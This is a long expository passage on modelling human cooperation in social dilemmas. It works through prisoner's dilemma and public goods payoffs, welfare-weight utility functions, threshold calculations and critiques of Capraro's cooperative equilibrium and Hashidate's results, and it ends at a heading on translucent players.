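# Self-interest against the common interest: modelling human cooperation as a trade-off between own payoff and total welfare

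## Cooperation that self-interest does not predict

People cooperate when they bear a cost so that others gain. They cooperate with relatives and colleagues, but also with strangers they will never meet again. Economists and psychologists study cooperation between strangers with small games played for money, in which the experimenter sets the payoff for each combination of choices. In many of these games, a player who wanted only money and reasoned correctly would refuse to cooperate. Many real players cooperate anyway. One explanation is that they feel a tension between self-interest and the common interest, and so give some weight to the group's total earnings.

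Judging that explanation takes an exact account of what self-interest predicts, and the prediction comes from game theory.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. If everyone moves once, without knowing what the others have chosen, a strategy is a choice, such as putting five cents into a common fund. A player may also randomise, for example by tossing a coin to decide between two choices. A strategy without randomising is a *pure* strategy. In an experiment the payoffs are sums of money, and total welfare is the sum of all the players' payoffs.

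Players who cannot see what the others are doing still have beliefs about it. A strategy is a *best response* to a belief if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff, which is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is. Some games have a *dominant* strategy, which gives a higher payoff than any alternative no matter what the others do. It is the best response to every belief, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

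A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. If every player has a dominant strategy, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play it, because in any other combination at least one player could gain by switching. The players may still all be able to do much better by changing their choices together.

### The prisoner's dilemma

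The best-known game with that gap dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the usual telling, the police hold two partners in crime in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

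In the laboratory the prison sentences become money and the two choices become "cooperate" and "defect". Researchers write the payoffs in two ways. The first uses T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection and S for the "sucker's" payoff of cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. In the second, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The last column of the table shows a version in US cents that Capraro (2013) uses as a worked example in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*.

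| Own choice | Other's choice | Own payoff in letters | Own payoff with b and c | Example (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T | b | 20 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | b − c | 15 |
| Defect | Defect | P | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | −c | 0 |

A player of the example game who wants only money will defect. If the other player cooperates, she earns 20 cents by defecting and 15 by cooperating. If the other player defects, she earns 5 cents by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays more in both cases, so it is dominant. The other player faces the same payoffs and also defects. Each earns 5 cents, though each would have earned 15 if both had cooperated.

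A self-interested player defects even if she expects the other player to cooperate. Suppose cooperating costs her c and gives the other player b, and let p be the probability she assigns to the other player cooperating. Her expected payoff is pb − c if she cooperates and pb if she defects. A higher p raises both payoffs by the same amount, so she always expects to earn c more by defecting.

The cost-benefit notation covers only some of the games that the letters T, R, P and S can describe. The example game fits both. Adding or subtracting a fixed sum from every payoff changes no comparison, and taking 5 cents off each one leaves 15, 10, 0 and −5, which is the cost-benefit game with b = 15 and c = 5. But in the cost-benefit form a player always gains the same amount, c, by defecting, whereas with the letters the gain against a cooperator (T − R) may differ from the gain against a defector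 (P − S). The ordering T > R > P > S also doesn't determine which outcome has the highest total for the pair. If T were 50 cents and the other payoffs were unchanged, one defector and one cooperator would earn 50 cents between them, and two cooperators only 30. Mutual cooperation has the highest total only if 2R exceeds T + S. The cost-benefit form always meets this condition, because every act of cooperation adds b − c to the total.

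### The public goods game

Larger groups usually play the linear public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment of y and decides how much of it, x, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. Player i earns

y − xᵢ + γ(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N),

where γ, the marginal return, is what each member of the group receives for every unit that anyone puts in. Its value lies between 1/N and 1, and each of these limits supplies one half of the conflict. Because γ is below 1, a player who contributes one more cent gets back less than a cent, and loses 1 − γ on it. This holds whatever the others contribute, since their contributions add the same amount to his earnings either way. So contributing nothing is dominant, and the only Nash equilibrium is an empty pool. Because γ is above 1/N, that same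 cent returns γN to the group as a whole, which is more than one cent. Total welfare is highest when everyone contributes everything.

In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2014) ran the game with groups of four, an endowment of 10 cents and a marginal return of 0.5. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 10 cents. If all contribute everything, the pool holds 40 cents and each player gets 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, he keeps his 10 cents and collects 15 from the pool, for a total of 25, and the others get 15 each. Compared with full cooperation, he gains 5 cents and the group loses 10.

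With two players, this game is a prisoner's dilemma in which players can cooperate partially. Each cent contributed costs the giver 1 − γ and brings the other player γ, so c = 1 − γ and b = γ. The condition b > c then becomes γ > 1/2, which is 1/N for a group of two. The same arithmetic applies to taking from a shared resource, as in the tragedy of the commons, where each farmer in a village decides whether to graze a sheep on shared land. Suppose there are ten farmers, and a sheep is worth 20 to its owner but does 50 of damage, shared equally by all ten. The owner keeps the sheep because the gain of 20 exceeds the owner's 5 share of the damage, but the village as a whole loses 30 on every sheep.

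### Which games count as social dilemmas

The common shape of these games has a formal definition. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, define a social dilemma as a game with two properties:

1. it has a unique Nash equilibrium, in pure strategies;
2. it has a unique combination of strategies, again pure, that maximises total welfare, and every player is better off there than in the Nash equilibrium.

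A player cooperates by playing their part in the combination of choices that maximises total welfare, and defects by playing their part in the Nash equilibrium. In the public goods game, cooperating means contributing everything and defecting means contributing nothing. Many people contribute half, which is neither, so the two terms don't describe everyone's behaviour.

Capraro and Halpern require uniqueness only because it makes definitions and calculations easier, and others define the class more broadly. For Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, a social dilemma is any game in which rational play leaves everyone worse off than another available outcome would. But many games have several equilibria, and theorists disagree about which one rational players would reach. In an example from Raub, Buskens and Corten, two people writing a paper together must each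 pick a software package. If both pick A, each gets 4, and if both pick B, each gets 3. If they pick differently, the one with A gets 0 and the one with B gets 2. Both matched outcomes are Nash equilibria. Theorists who expect players to settle on the better equilibrium would not call this a social dilemma, but those who expect caution would, because B earns 2.5 on average against a partner equally likely to pick either package, while A earns only 2. Capraro and Halpern's narrower definition excludes such games and so avoids this disagreement. It still includes the prisoner's dilemma in its cost-benefit form, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and Bertrand competition.

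### What players want and how they reason

The prediction that nobody cooperates assumes that players care only about their own money, and that they work out their best responses and end up in a Nash equilibrium. The first assumption is about preferences and the second is about reasoning. Together they make up the *pure self-interest model*.

Game theory itself makes assumptions only about how players reason. Raub and colleagues point out that a player's utility may depend on what others receive, on fairness or on anything else, and that "utility = own money" is an extra assumption the analyst adds. Gintis (2005) similarly argues that the ordinary concept of rationality in economics more widely assumes little and is compatible with caring about what others earn.

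An experiment in which people cooperate therefore does not by itself refute Nash equilibrium. In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) argues that experimenters had been too quick to claim such refutations, because they specified rules and sums of money but mostly did not measure the players' preferences, which are also part of a game. In his example, a proposer offers a partner either half of a sum or a tenth of it, and the partner can turn down the tenth and leave both with nothing. The prediction that the proposer offers a tenth and the partner accepts depends on five hypotheses: that the partner prefers a tenth to nothing, that she acts on her preferences, that the proposer knows both of these things, that he prefers nine tenths to a half, and that he acts on his own preferences and knowledge. When partners turn down small offers, at least one of these hypotheses is false. Weibull thinks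 the obvious one to doubt is that the partner prefers a tenth to nothing.

Predicting defection in the prisoner's dilemma takes few assumptions. Defecting is dominant, so the prediction does not depend on what either player knows or believes about the other. It requires only that a player prefers more money to less and does not pick an option that pays less in every case. Cooperation in this game is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence against the assumption about preferences. A player may misread the payoffs, though this is a more serious worry in the public goods game, where seeing the loss from contributing takes a little arithmetic. A player may also doubt that changing their own choice would leave the other player's choice unchanged, an assumption so ordinary that textbooks seldom state it.

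Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, describe two main kinds of explanation for this cooperation. Theories of social preferences assume that players are rational but also care about total welfare, equal payoffs or returning kindness. Theories of heuristics relax the assumption of rationality and let people follow rules of thumb. Other proposals also change how players reason. In quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer. In Capraro's cooperative equilibrium, players forecast how the game would go if they formed coalitions, and act on the best forecast. Capraro and Halpern keep the assumption that players want money, but suppose that they are "translucent", meaning they think that others may detect a decision to defect and respond to it.

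Adding a concern for other people's money may not be enough to correct the assumption about preferences. Capraro and Perc (2021) argue in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* that people act unselfishly because they want to do what they personally think is right, whatever the payoffs. On that view, no formula based only on sums of money, including one that weighs total welfare, can fully explain their behaviour. Bounded rationality also leaves some behaviour unexplained. In their review of the field, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) point out that limits on calculation cannot explain why people give money away when the most profitable choice is obvious.

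### Why experimenters use strangers who meet once

Purely selfish players also cooperate under some conditions, and a test of the self-interest model has to remove those conditions. Suppose the two players in Capraro's example expect to keep meeting, with no fixed last round, and each will defect for good once the other has defected. Defecting now gains a player 5 cents but loses 10 cents in every later round, when the player earns 5 cents instead of 15. A selfish player who expects enough later rounds therefore cooperates. Reputation has a similar effect, because third parties may decline to help a known defector. Relatives also have an evolutionary reason to cooperate, since a tendency to help kin can spread through the genes that kin share.

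The biologist Martin Nowak listed five routes to cooperation in 2006: kin selection, repeated meetings, reputation, network structure and competition between groups. Capraro and Halpern observe that none of them seems to operate in a one-shot anonymous game, where strangers play once, usually over computers, and have no later dealings. Barcelo and Capraro chose one-shot games partly because repetition brings noise and spillovers from one round to the next, which make it hard to isolate the effect of any single feature of the game.

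Group results can also mislead because a minority can determine them. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, show that a minority of selfish people can make a whole group uncooperative if their behavior gives everyone else an incentive to copy them, and that a minority who care about others can have the opposite effect. The behavior of a market or a long-running group is therefore a poor guide to what most of its members want. A single choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a better guide. Capraro and Perc, following David Rand, call cooperation in that game "pure" cooperation, which costs the cooperator money whatever the other player does. Strategic cooperation may earn the cooperator more money if the other player responds well.

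Experimenters can remove future consequences from a one-shot anonymous game, but they cannot remove the habits that players bring with them. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) therefore goes too far in describing such games as showing behaviour in its purest form, undistorted by future consequences or social influence. Capraro and Halpern, drawing on work by Rand and others, argue that players carry into the laboratory the strategies and beliefs that serve them in daily life, where others notice and react. A person may cooperate with a stranger because cooperating has usually benefited them. If that is the explanation, they are misreasoning about the game, and their preferences may be as selfish as the standard model assumes.

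The simplest change to the assumption about preferences is to add a concern for total welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs the player c and adds b − c to the pair's total earnings, so a player who puts enough weight on the total will cooperate, and more readily when b is large. Experiments are needed to determine whether the assumption about preferences or the one about reasoning fails, and whether a single weight on total welfare is enough to correct the prediction.

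## A utility function that weighs own payoff against total welfare

Suppose a player wants money for herself and also wants the group to earn a lot. Barcelo and Capraro describe such a player as feeling a tension between self-interest and the common interest, and they express it with a single number. Write πᵢ for what player i earns and W for total welfare, which includes her own earnings. She chooses so as to maximise

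Uᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)πᵢ + αᵢW.

The welfare weight αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from person to person. A player with a weight of 0 cares only about her own money, and a player with a weight of 1 cares only about the total. Barcelo and Capraro's published utility function attaches α to the player's own payoff, although they describe it as how much she cares about total welfare. Attaching α to the total fits that description, so a higher weight means more concern for the group.

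A player's own payoff appears twice in the formula, once by itself and once inside W. Its two coefficients, 1 − α and α, add up to 1, so the formula simplifies to

Uᵢ = πᵢ + αᵢ × (the sum of everyone else's payoffs).

A person values a cent of her own at one cent and a cent for anyone else at α cents. If α is 0.3, she will give up at most 3 cents to bring the others 10.

Both versions of the formula describe the same choices in every game. No experiment on people's choices can therefore distinguish someone who wants the group to earn as much as possible, whoever gets the money, from someone who cares equally about each of the other players. Describing the choices of someone who cares more about friends, or about the poorest player, requires a different formula.

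The model also implies that a person prefers to give up money only if others gain more than she loses. Giving someone 10 cents costs her 10 cents and is worth 10α cents to her, so she keeps the money unless α is exactly 1, when she is indifferent. Some people are more generous. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment in which about one person in six strictly preferred that a stranger receive a sum of money they could have kept for themselves. No α between 0 and 1 produces that preference.

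### Earlier versions and other scales

The idea is much older than the experiments. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, modelled a person as maximising their own utility plus a fraction of someone else's. A fraction of 0 describes an egoist, and a fraction of 1 describes someone who values the other's happiness as much as their own. Edgeworth's utility was pleasure, whereas experimenters use money, which they can control and measure. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, study "altruistic" versions of games, in which each player receives their own payoff plus a fraction of total welfare. They credit the economist John Ledyard's 1995 work as one source of the idea.

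A fuller formula comes from Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. Their players care about themselves, about the total and about whoever ends up with least:

Vᵢ = (1 − λ)πᵢ + λ[δ × (lowest payoff in the group) + (1 − δ)W].

Here λ measures concern for others, and δ divides that concern between the worst-off player and the total. If δ is 0, λ is the welfare weight α. For two players, Charness and Rabin also weight the other player's payoff by ρ when one is ahead and by σ when one is behind. A positive δ makes ρ larger than σ, because a player who is ahead helps the worst-off person by raising the other's payoff. If δ is 0, ρ and σ both equal α/(1 + α).

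Published weights are easy to misread because papers use different scales. Charness and Rabin make the weights on the two players add up to 1, so a person who values the other's money as much as her own has a ρ of 0.5, not 1. Computer scientists use other scales. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained learning agents in simulated resource games. Each agent kept a share of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the others, and the researchers estimated the largest share agents could keep with the group still cooperating fully. The table converts each scale to α and gives the value on each scale for a player with an α of 1/3 in a two-person game.

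| Scale | What the player maximises | Conversion | Value if α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare weight α | (1 − α) × own + α × total | α | 1/3 |
| Added share L, in Apt and Schäfer | own + L × total | L = α/(1 − α) | 1/2 |
| Weight ρ = σ, in Charness and Rabin | (1 − ρ) × own + ρ × other's | ρ = α/(1 + α) | 1/4 |
| Share kept s, in Willis and colleagues | s × own + (1 − s) × average of the others | s = 1/(1 + α(N − 1)) | 3/4 |

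Apt and Schäfer use their scale to measure games instead of people. The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest L at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium. Despite the name, it measures how much players must care about the total for full cooperation to be stable. Each way a single player could deviate from the highest-total outcome gives a ratio, the player's gain divided by the fall in the total, and the selfishness level is the largest of these ratios.

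### How much weight cooperation takes

On the α scale the calculation is even simpler. A player cooperates if α times what the others gain is at least what it costs her. The threshold weight is therefore

(own cost of cooperating) / (what the others gain from it).

In the cost-benefit prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, so the threshold is c/b. In Capraro's example game, with payoffs of 20, 15, 5 and 0 cents, b is 15 and c is 5, so the threshold is 1/3. A player with exactly that weight is indifferent. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives her a utility of 15 + 15/3 = 20, and defecting gives her 20 + 0/3 = 20.

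In the public goods game, each cent contributed costs the giver 1 − γ and brings γ to each of the N − 1 others. The threshold is

(1 − γ) / (γ(N − 1)).

With four players and a marginal return of 0.5, as in Barcelo and Capraro's small groups, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, again 1/3. In the village commons with ten farmers, keeping a sheep off the land costs its owner a net 15 and saves the other nine farmers a total of 45, so the threshold is 1/3 there too. Apt and Schäfer derive selfishness levels of c/(b − c) for the two-player prisoner's dilemma and (1 − γ)/(γN − 1) for the public goods game, which convert to these thresholds.

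Adding players to a public goods game can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on what the experimenter holds fixed. With γ fixed at 0.5, going from four players to forty cuts the threshold from 1/3 to 1/39, because each contribution benefits 39 other people. If the experimenter instead always doubles the pool, γ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the threshold rises from 1/3 to about 0.49.

Each cent contributed has the same cost and the same benefit as the one before, so a player above the threshold contributes everything and a player below it contributes nothing. Only a player exactly at the threshold would be willing to give half. Many people do give half, which is evidence against the simple formula, though a version in which extra money matters less and less could explain their choice.

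Some games have no threshold below 1. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for price competition, for quantity competition, and for a commons in which each user takes an amount x of a shared resource and earns x(1 − the total taken). Total welfare in the commons is highest when the users together take half. If ten users each take 0.05 and one of them increases this to 0.06, that user gains 0.0044 and the other nine lose 0.0045 between them, so only a weight of about 0.98 or more would prevent the increase. Preventing smaller increases requires a weight even closer to 1.

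Apt and Schäfer interpret this to mean that no amount of sharing in total welfare can lead players to the optimum. That is correct, but it understates what partial concern achieves. If all ten users put a weight of 0 on total welfare, together they take about 91 per cent of the resource and earn 33 per cent of the highest possible total. With a weight of 0.5, they take about 65 per cent and earn 92 per cent of that total.

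### From individual weights to cooperation rates

With a single weight, the model predicts only whether a person cooperates in each game. Experiments measure the share of people who cooperate, so the model needs weights that vary across people to predict that share. The predicted cooperation rate is the share of people whose weight is at or above the threshold.

Take ten imaginary people with weights of 0, 0, 0, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25, 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9.

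| Game | Threshold | Cooperators out of ten | Pure self-interest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 2c | 0.50 | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 3c | 0.33 | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 5c | 0.20 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 10c | 0.10 | 6 | 0 |
| Public goods, N = 4, γ = 0.3 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| Public goods, N = 4, γ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 0 |
| Public goods, N = 4, γ = 0.75 | 0.11 | 6 | 0 |
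| Public goods, N = 40, γ = 0.5 | 0.03 | 7 | 0 |

The pure self-interest model predicts no cooperation, even with better payoffs, as long as the game remains a social dilemma. When the weights vary between people, cooperation rises with the benefit and falls with the cost. At most seven people cooperate, because three have no concern for others.

The rate rises in steps here because there are gaps between the ten people's weights. Capraro and Halpern face the same problem in their model, where players differ in how likely they think others are to notice a defection. They solve it by assuming that every range of values, however narrow, contains some people. Under the same assumption about α, any fall in the threshold raises the predicted rate.

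### When cooperation depends on the other player's choice

The threshold c/b is the same whether the other player cooperates or defects. With general payoffs T, R, P and S, there are two thresholds.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating costs T − R and raises the other's payoff from S to R. A player cooperates if

α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

If the other player defects, cooperating costs P − S and raises the other's payoff from P to T. A player cooperates if

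α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Researchers often call T − R "greed", the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S "fear", the loss from being exploited. The threshold against a cooperator is higher than the threshold against a defector exactly when greed exceeds fear.

Changing one payoff at a time in Capraro's example game separates the thresholds. The last column shows what a player with a weight of 1/2 chooses.

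| T, R, P, S (cents) | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Choice if α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 5, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | cooperates either way |
| 25, 15, 5, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | does the opposite of the other player |
| 20, 15, 10, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | does the same as the other player |

When T is raised to 25, two players with a weight of 1/2 end up with one cooperating and the other defecting, and neither wants to switch. The defector would give up 10 cents by cooperating and bring the other player 15, which is too little at a weight of 1/2. The cooperator would gain 5 cents by defecting but cost the other player 20.

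With P raised to 10, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for the same two players. If both cooperate, each values the result at 22.5 (15 cents plus half of the other's 15) and would value a switch to defecting at 20. If both defect, each values the result at 15 and would value a switch to cooperating at 10. The players' concern for each other does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

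A player who does not know what the other will do has to weigh the two cases by their chances. If p is her believed chance that the other cooperates, her threshold becomes the expected cost divided by the expected benefit:

[p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)] / [p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P)].

In the game with P = 10, a player with a weight of 1/2 cooperates if she thinks the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate.

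Concern for the worst-off player makes beliefs about the other player's choice matter even in the cost-benefit game. Under Charness and Rabin's fuller formula, a player cooperates with a cooperator if λ is at least c/(b + δc), and with a defector if λ is at least c/((1 − δ)b). For b = 15, c = 5 and δ = 1/2, these thresholds are about 0.29 and 0.67. Cooperating with a defector leaves the cooperator worst off, so her concern for the worst-off player makes her less willing to do so.

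### Private and mistaken beliefs about altruism

People rarely know how much a stranger cares about them. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies prisoner's dilemmas in which each player's utility is their own payoff plus α times the other's, and each player knows only their own α. A player's beliefs about the other's α matter only through p, the probability they imply that the other will cooperate. Each player therefore cooperates if their own α is above a threshold that depends on p. In equilibrium, if both players have the same correct beliefs about the population, p must equal the share of people who cooperate.

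Hashidate's main result is that this condition can have more than one solution when fear exceeds greed. The worked example is the game with P = 10 in different units, with weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. If everyone expects everyone to cooperate, the threshold is 1/3 and everyone cooperates. If the same people, facing the same payoffs, expect defection, the threshold is 1 and nobody cooperates. When greed exceeds fear, expecting cooperation makes defecting more attractive, and there is only one equilibrium in which everybody follows the same rule. In Hashidate's example of this, with T, R, P and S of 10, 5, 1 and 0, about 57 per cent cooperate.

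In the fear game, the equilibrium with full cooperation is more stable than the one without cooperation. If players expected one person in ten to cooperate, 14 per cent would, and if they then expected 14 per cent, 20 per cent would, and so on until everyone cooperated. But this population contains nobody with a weight below 1/3. If a fifth of it were replaced with people who care only about their own money, the most cooperative equilibrium would drop from 100 per cent cooperation to 40 per cent. If a third were replaced, the only equilibrium would be one without cooperation.

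Hashidate also lets players' beliefs about each other differ and be wrong. In the game with P = 10, two players with modest weights of 0.4 will both cooperate if each thinks the other is at least 86 per cent likely to cooperate, even if the population gives them no reason to think so. Hashidate concludes from results like this that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other. This is too strong, because beliefs affect only players whose weight lies between the two thresholds. In this game, someone with a weight below 1/3 defects whatever they believe, and in the cost-benefit game beliefs don't change anyone's choice.

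Two other claims in the paper need care. Proposition 3.1, which covers the case where both players know each other's weights, is the wrong way round for games in which fear exceeds greed. As printed, it has players with a weight of zero cooperating, though defecting is dominant for them. Hashidate also argues that players who distrust their own beliefs, and so lean towards pessimism, may stop cooperating. This argument works when fear exceeds greed, but the numerical example is the game with payoffs 10, 5, 1 and 0, where greed exceeds fear. By Hashidate's own threshold rule, a player in that game who expects less cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate, so pessimism should make her more willing to do so.

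### Why more concern for the total does not always raise it

In a social dilemma, a high enough weight on total welfare makes full cooperation an equilibrium, but it does not always remove the bad equilibria, as we saw in the game with P = 10. In a starker example from Apt and Schäfer, two players each earn 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium at every weight, because neither player can raise anyone's payoff by switching alone.

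Outside social dilemmas, concern for others can create a bad equilibrium that selfish players would avoid. Suppose two colleagues share files and both use an old program, which is worth 1 to each of them. If one switches to a new program alone, that colleague gets 2 and the other, who can no longer open the files, gets −2. If both switch, each gets 3. Selfish colleagues both switch, because switching gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. Now give each a weight of 1/2. If the other stays, staying is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and switching is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so each may stay for the other's sake, and together they get 2 instead of 6. Both switching is still an equilibrium, but at any weight above 1/3, both staying is one too.

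Hashidate reports a different result that sounds similar, that a more altruistic opponent makes a player cooperate less when fear exceeds greed. This concerns only the equilibrium in which both players randomise, so it does not predict that altruistic people meet with more defection in general. In that equilibrium, each player cooperates just often enough to leave the other indifferent, and a more altruistic opponent is indifferent at a lower chance of cooperation. In the game with P = 10, that chance is 2/3 if the opponent's weight is 0.5 and 1/2 if it is 0.6.

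### The four premises

Using the model to explain cooperation in experiments takes four premises:

1. People give weight to other people's payoffs.
2. What they weigh is the total, not how equal the payoffs are.
3. The weight carries over from one game to another.
4. Given their weights, people choose best responses to what they expect others to do.

Cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas is strong but not conclusive evidence that people give weight to others' payoffs.

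The claim that people care about the total is hard to test because, as Charness and Rabin point out, a helpful sacrifice in the games economists usually studied both raised the total and reduced inequality. In Capraro's example game, cooperating with a cooperator replaces payoffs of 20 and 0 cents with 15 cents each, which should please a player with either motive. The two motives favour different choices when the other player defects. Cooperating then replaces 5 cents each with 0 and 20, which raises the total by 10 cents but creates a wide gap. A player whose weight on total welfare is above 1/3 cooperates, while a player who cares about equality and not about the total defects. The experimenter therefore needs to know what players expect each other to do, or must design choices in which helping increases inequality, as Charness and Rabin did.

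Weights can carry over from game to game in two senses: the spread of weights in the population may stay the same, which is enough to predict how cooperation rates change, or each individual may keep the same weight. Charness and Rabin did not test whether the same people behaved consistently across their games. Hashidate cites 2021 work by Hedegaard and colleagues as showing that such preferences are stable within a person across games and over time. Reciprocity threatens both kinds of stability, because a weight that changes with the other player's conduct is not a fixed trait. Charness and Rabin allow for this with a parameter that lowers the weight on someone who has behaved badly. A one-shot game with simultaneous choices is the fairest place to look for a stable weight, because neither player has seen the other do anything yet.

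The model assumes that players choose best responses. In the cost-benefit prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, they can do this by comparing their own cost with the others' gain. In other games, they must also have correct beliefs about what others will do for the prediction to be an equilibrium. Charness and Rabin define a "social-welfare equilibrium" as a Nash equilibrium of the game that results when each player's utility replaces their money payoff.

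A sceptic may object that a free parameter explains anything: if someone cooperates, their weight was high, and if not, it was low. For one choice in one game this is a fair complaint. It loses force as soon as the same people, or the same population, play several games, because the model then forbids a good deal:

- Someone who cooperates at a threshold of 0.5 must also cooperate at 0.3. A person who does the opposite, other than by mistake, contradicts the model.
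- In the cost-benefit game only the ratio c/b matters, so doubling the cost and the benefit together should leave cooperation unchanged.
- Nobody should pay a cost that exceeds the total gain to the others.
- Two games with the same threshold should produce the same cooperation rate in the same population, however different they look.

The two small games in Barcelo and Capraro's experiments allow a rough check of the last prediction. Both have a threshold of 1/3, and their players came from the same online labour market. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 per cent of 75 players cooperated, and in the four-person public goods game, 31 per cent of 62 players contributed everything. With so few players, chance could easily produce a gap of ten points, so the gap does not count against equal rates. The public goods game does count against the all-or-nothing prediction, because another 21 per cent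 of its players contributed only part of their endowment.

Requiring one utility function to fit many games has also ruled out alternatives. Capraro and Halpern list six regularities from four social dilemmas, among them that cooperation rises with the marginal return in public goods games and falls as the bonus grows in the traveller's dilemma. Of the seven other approaches they check, they find that only Charness and Rabin's clearly reproduces all six, in its fuller form, which includes a term for the worst-off player. Barcelo and Capraro count two free parameters in that form and one in the model with only the welfare weight. The simpler model predicts that group size has no effect in their N-person prisoner's dilemma, but larger groups cooperated less.

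## Models that change how players reason instead of what they want

The welfare-weight model keeps ordinary reasoning but has players care about total welfare as well as their own payoff. Several theorists instead assume that players want only money, and bring in the common interest through how players reason about the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants only money and takes the other's choice as fixed will always defect. To explain cooperation, these models must therefore reject some step of that dominance argument.

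### Cooperative equilibrium

Capraro observes that cooperation rates vary with the payoffs and infers that sorting people into selfish and cooperative types can hardly yield predictions, since the same person may cooperate or defect. This doesn't follow, because a fixed welfare weight is also a type and predicts such changes. Someone with a weight of 0.4 cooperates when b is three times c and defects when it is twice c. But Capraro's alternative doesn't depend on this inference. His players forecast the value of each arrangement of coalitions and act on the best forecast.

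With two players there are two arrangements. In the selfish one, each looks after herself and both play the Nash equilibrium, which in the example game with payoffs of 20, 15, 5 and 0 cents gives each a sure 5 cents. In the cooperative one, the pair acts as a single player who wants the largest total, so both cooperate and earn 15. Each could gain by slipping out of this coalition, so Capraro discounts its value in four steps:

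1. The *incentive* to leave is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator: 20 − 15 = 5.
2. The *risk* of leaving is what she loses, compared with mutual cooperation, if the other defects too: 15 − 5 = 10.
3. The probability that the other player leaves is the incentive divided by the sum of incentive and risk: 5/15 = 1/3.
4. A player who stays while the other leaves gets 0, so the forecast is 15 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 10.

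Since 10 is more than 5, the players adopt the cooperative forecast. They do not then simply cooperate. The forecast works as a tacit agreement that restricts the game to combinations of strategies in which both players expect at least 10 cents, and the cooperative equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of this restricted game. If both cooperate with probability q, each expects

15q² + 20q(1 − q) + 5(1 − q)² = 5 + 10q,

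which reaches 10 at q = 1/2. A player who cooperated less would push the other's expected payoff below 10, and one who cooperated more would push her own below it, so neither can move.

For payoffs of 10, 7, 3 and 0, the same steps give an incentive of 3, a risk of 4 and a probability of leaving of 3/7. The forecast is 7 × 4/7 = 4, more than the 3 from mutual defection. Each player expects 3 + 4q, which equals the forecast when q is 1/4. Capraro treats these numbers as population averages and compares them with observed cooperation rates of 58 and 65 per cent in two versions of the first game and 37 per cent in a laboratory run of the second.

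In the cost-benefit notation the probability of leaving is c/b, the forecast is b − 2c, and

q = (b − 2c)/(b − c)

whenever b is more than 2c. At or below that point the model predicts no cooperation at all. The welfare-weight model predicts that anyone with a weight of at least 1/2 still cooperates at b = 2c, so games with small benefits can separate the two. The probability of leaving is also the threshold weight under another name. If people's weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share c/b of them would defect, exactly as Capraro's players expect, and the cooperation rates in his two games would be 2/3 and 4/7 instead of 1/2 and 1/4.

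Capraro argues that rivals such as quantal response equilibrium and inequity aversion contain free parameters and so are "not predictive, but descriptive". His model does have the advantage that a researcher can compute 1/2 and 1/4 from the payoffs alone. But its third step is, as Capraro grants, only one of many ways to turn incentive and risk into a probability. If players compared the squares of the two numbers, the probability of leaving would fall to 25/125 in the first game and 9/25 in the second, and predicted cooperation would be 70 and 37 per cent. Taken together, these predictions are somewhat closer than his own to the rates he cites. His model's exponent of 1 is also a parameter value, even though nobody estimated it. The experiments were also already in print, so matching them is a weaker test than forecasting new ones.

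The model also does not explain why a player with selfish payoffs would respect the restriction, which is not itself selfish. In the example game, she stays at one half because the other player's payoff would otherwise drop below 10 cents, which would not matter to someone who wanted only her own money.

### Translucent players

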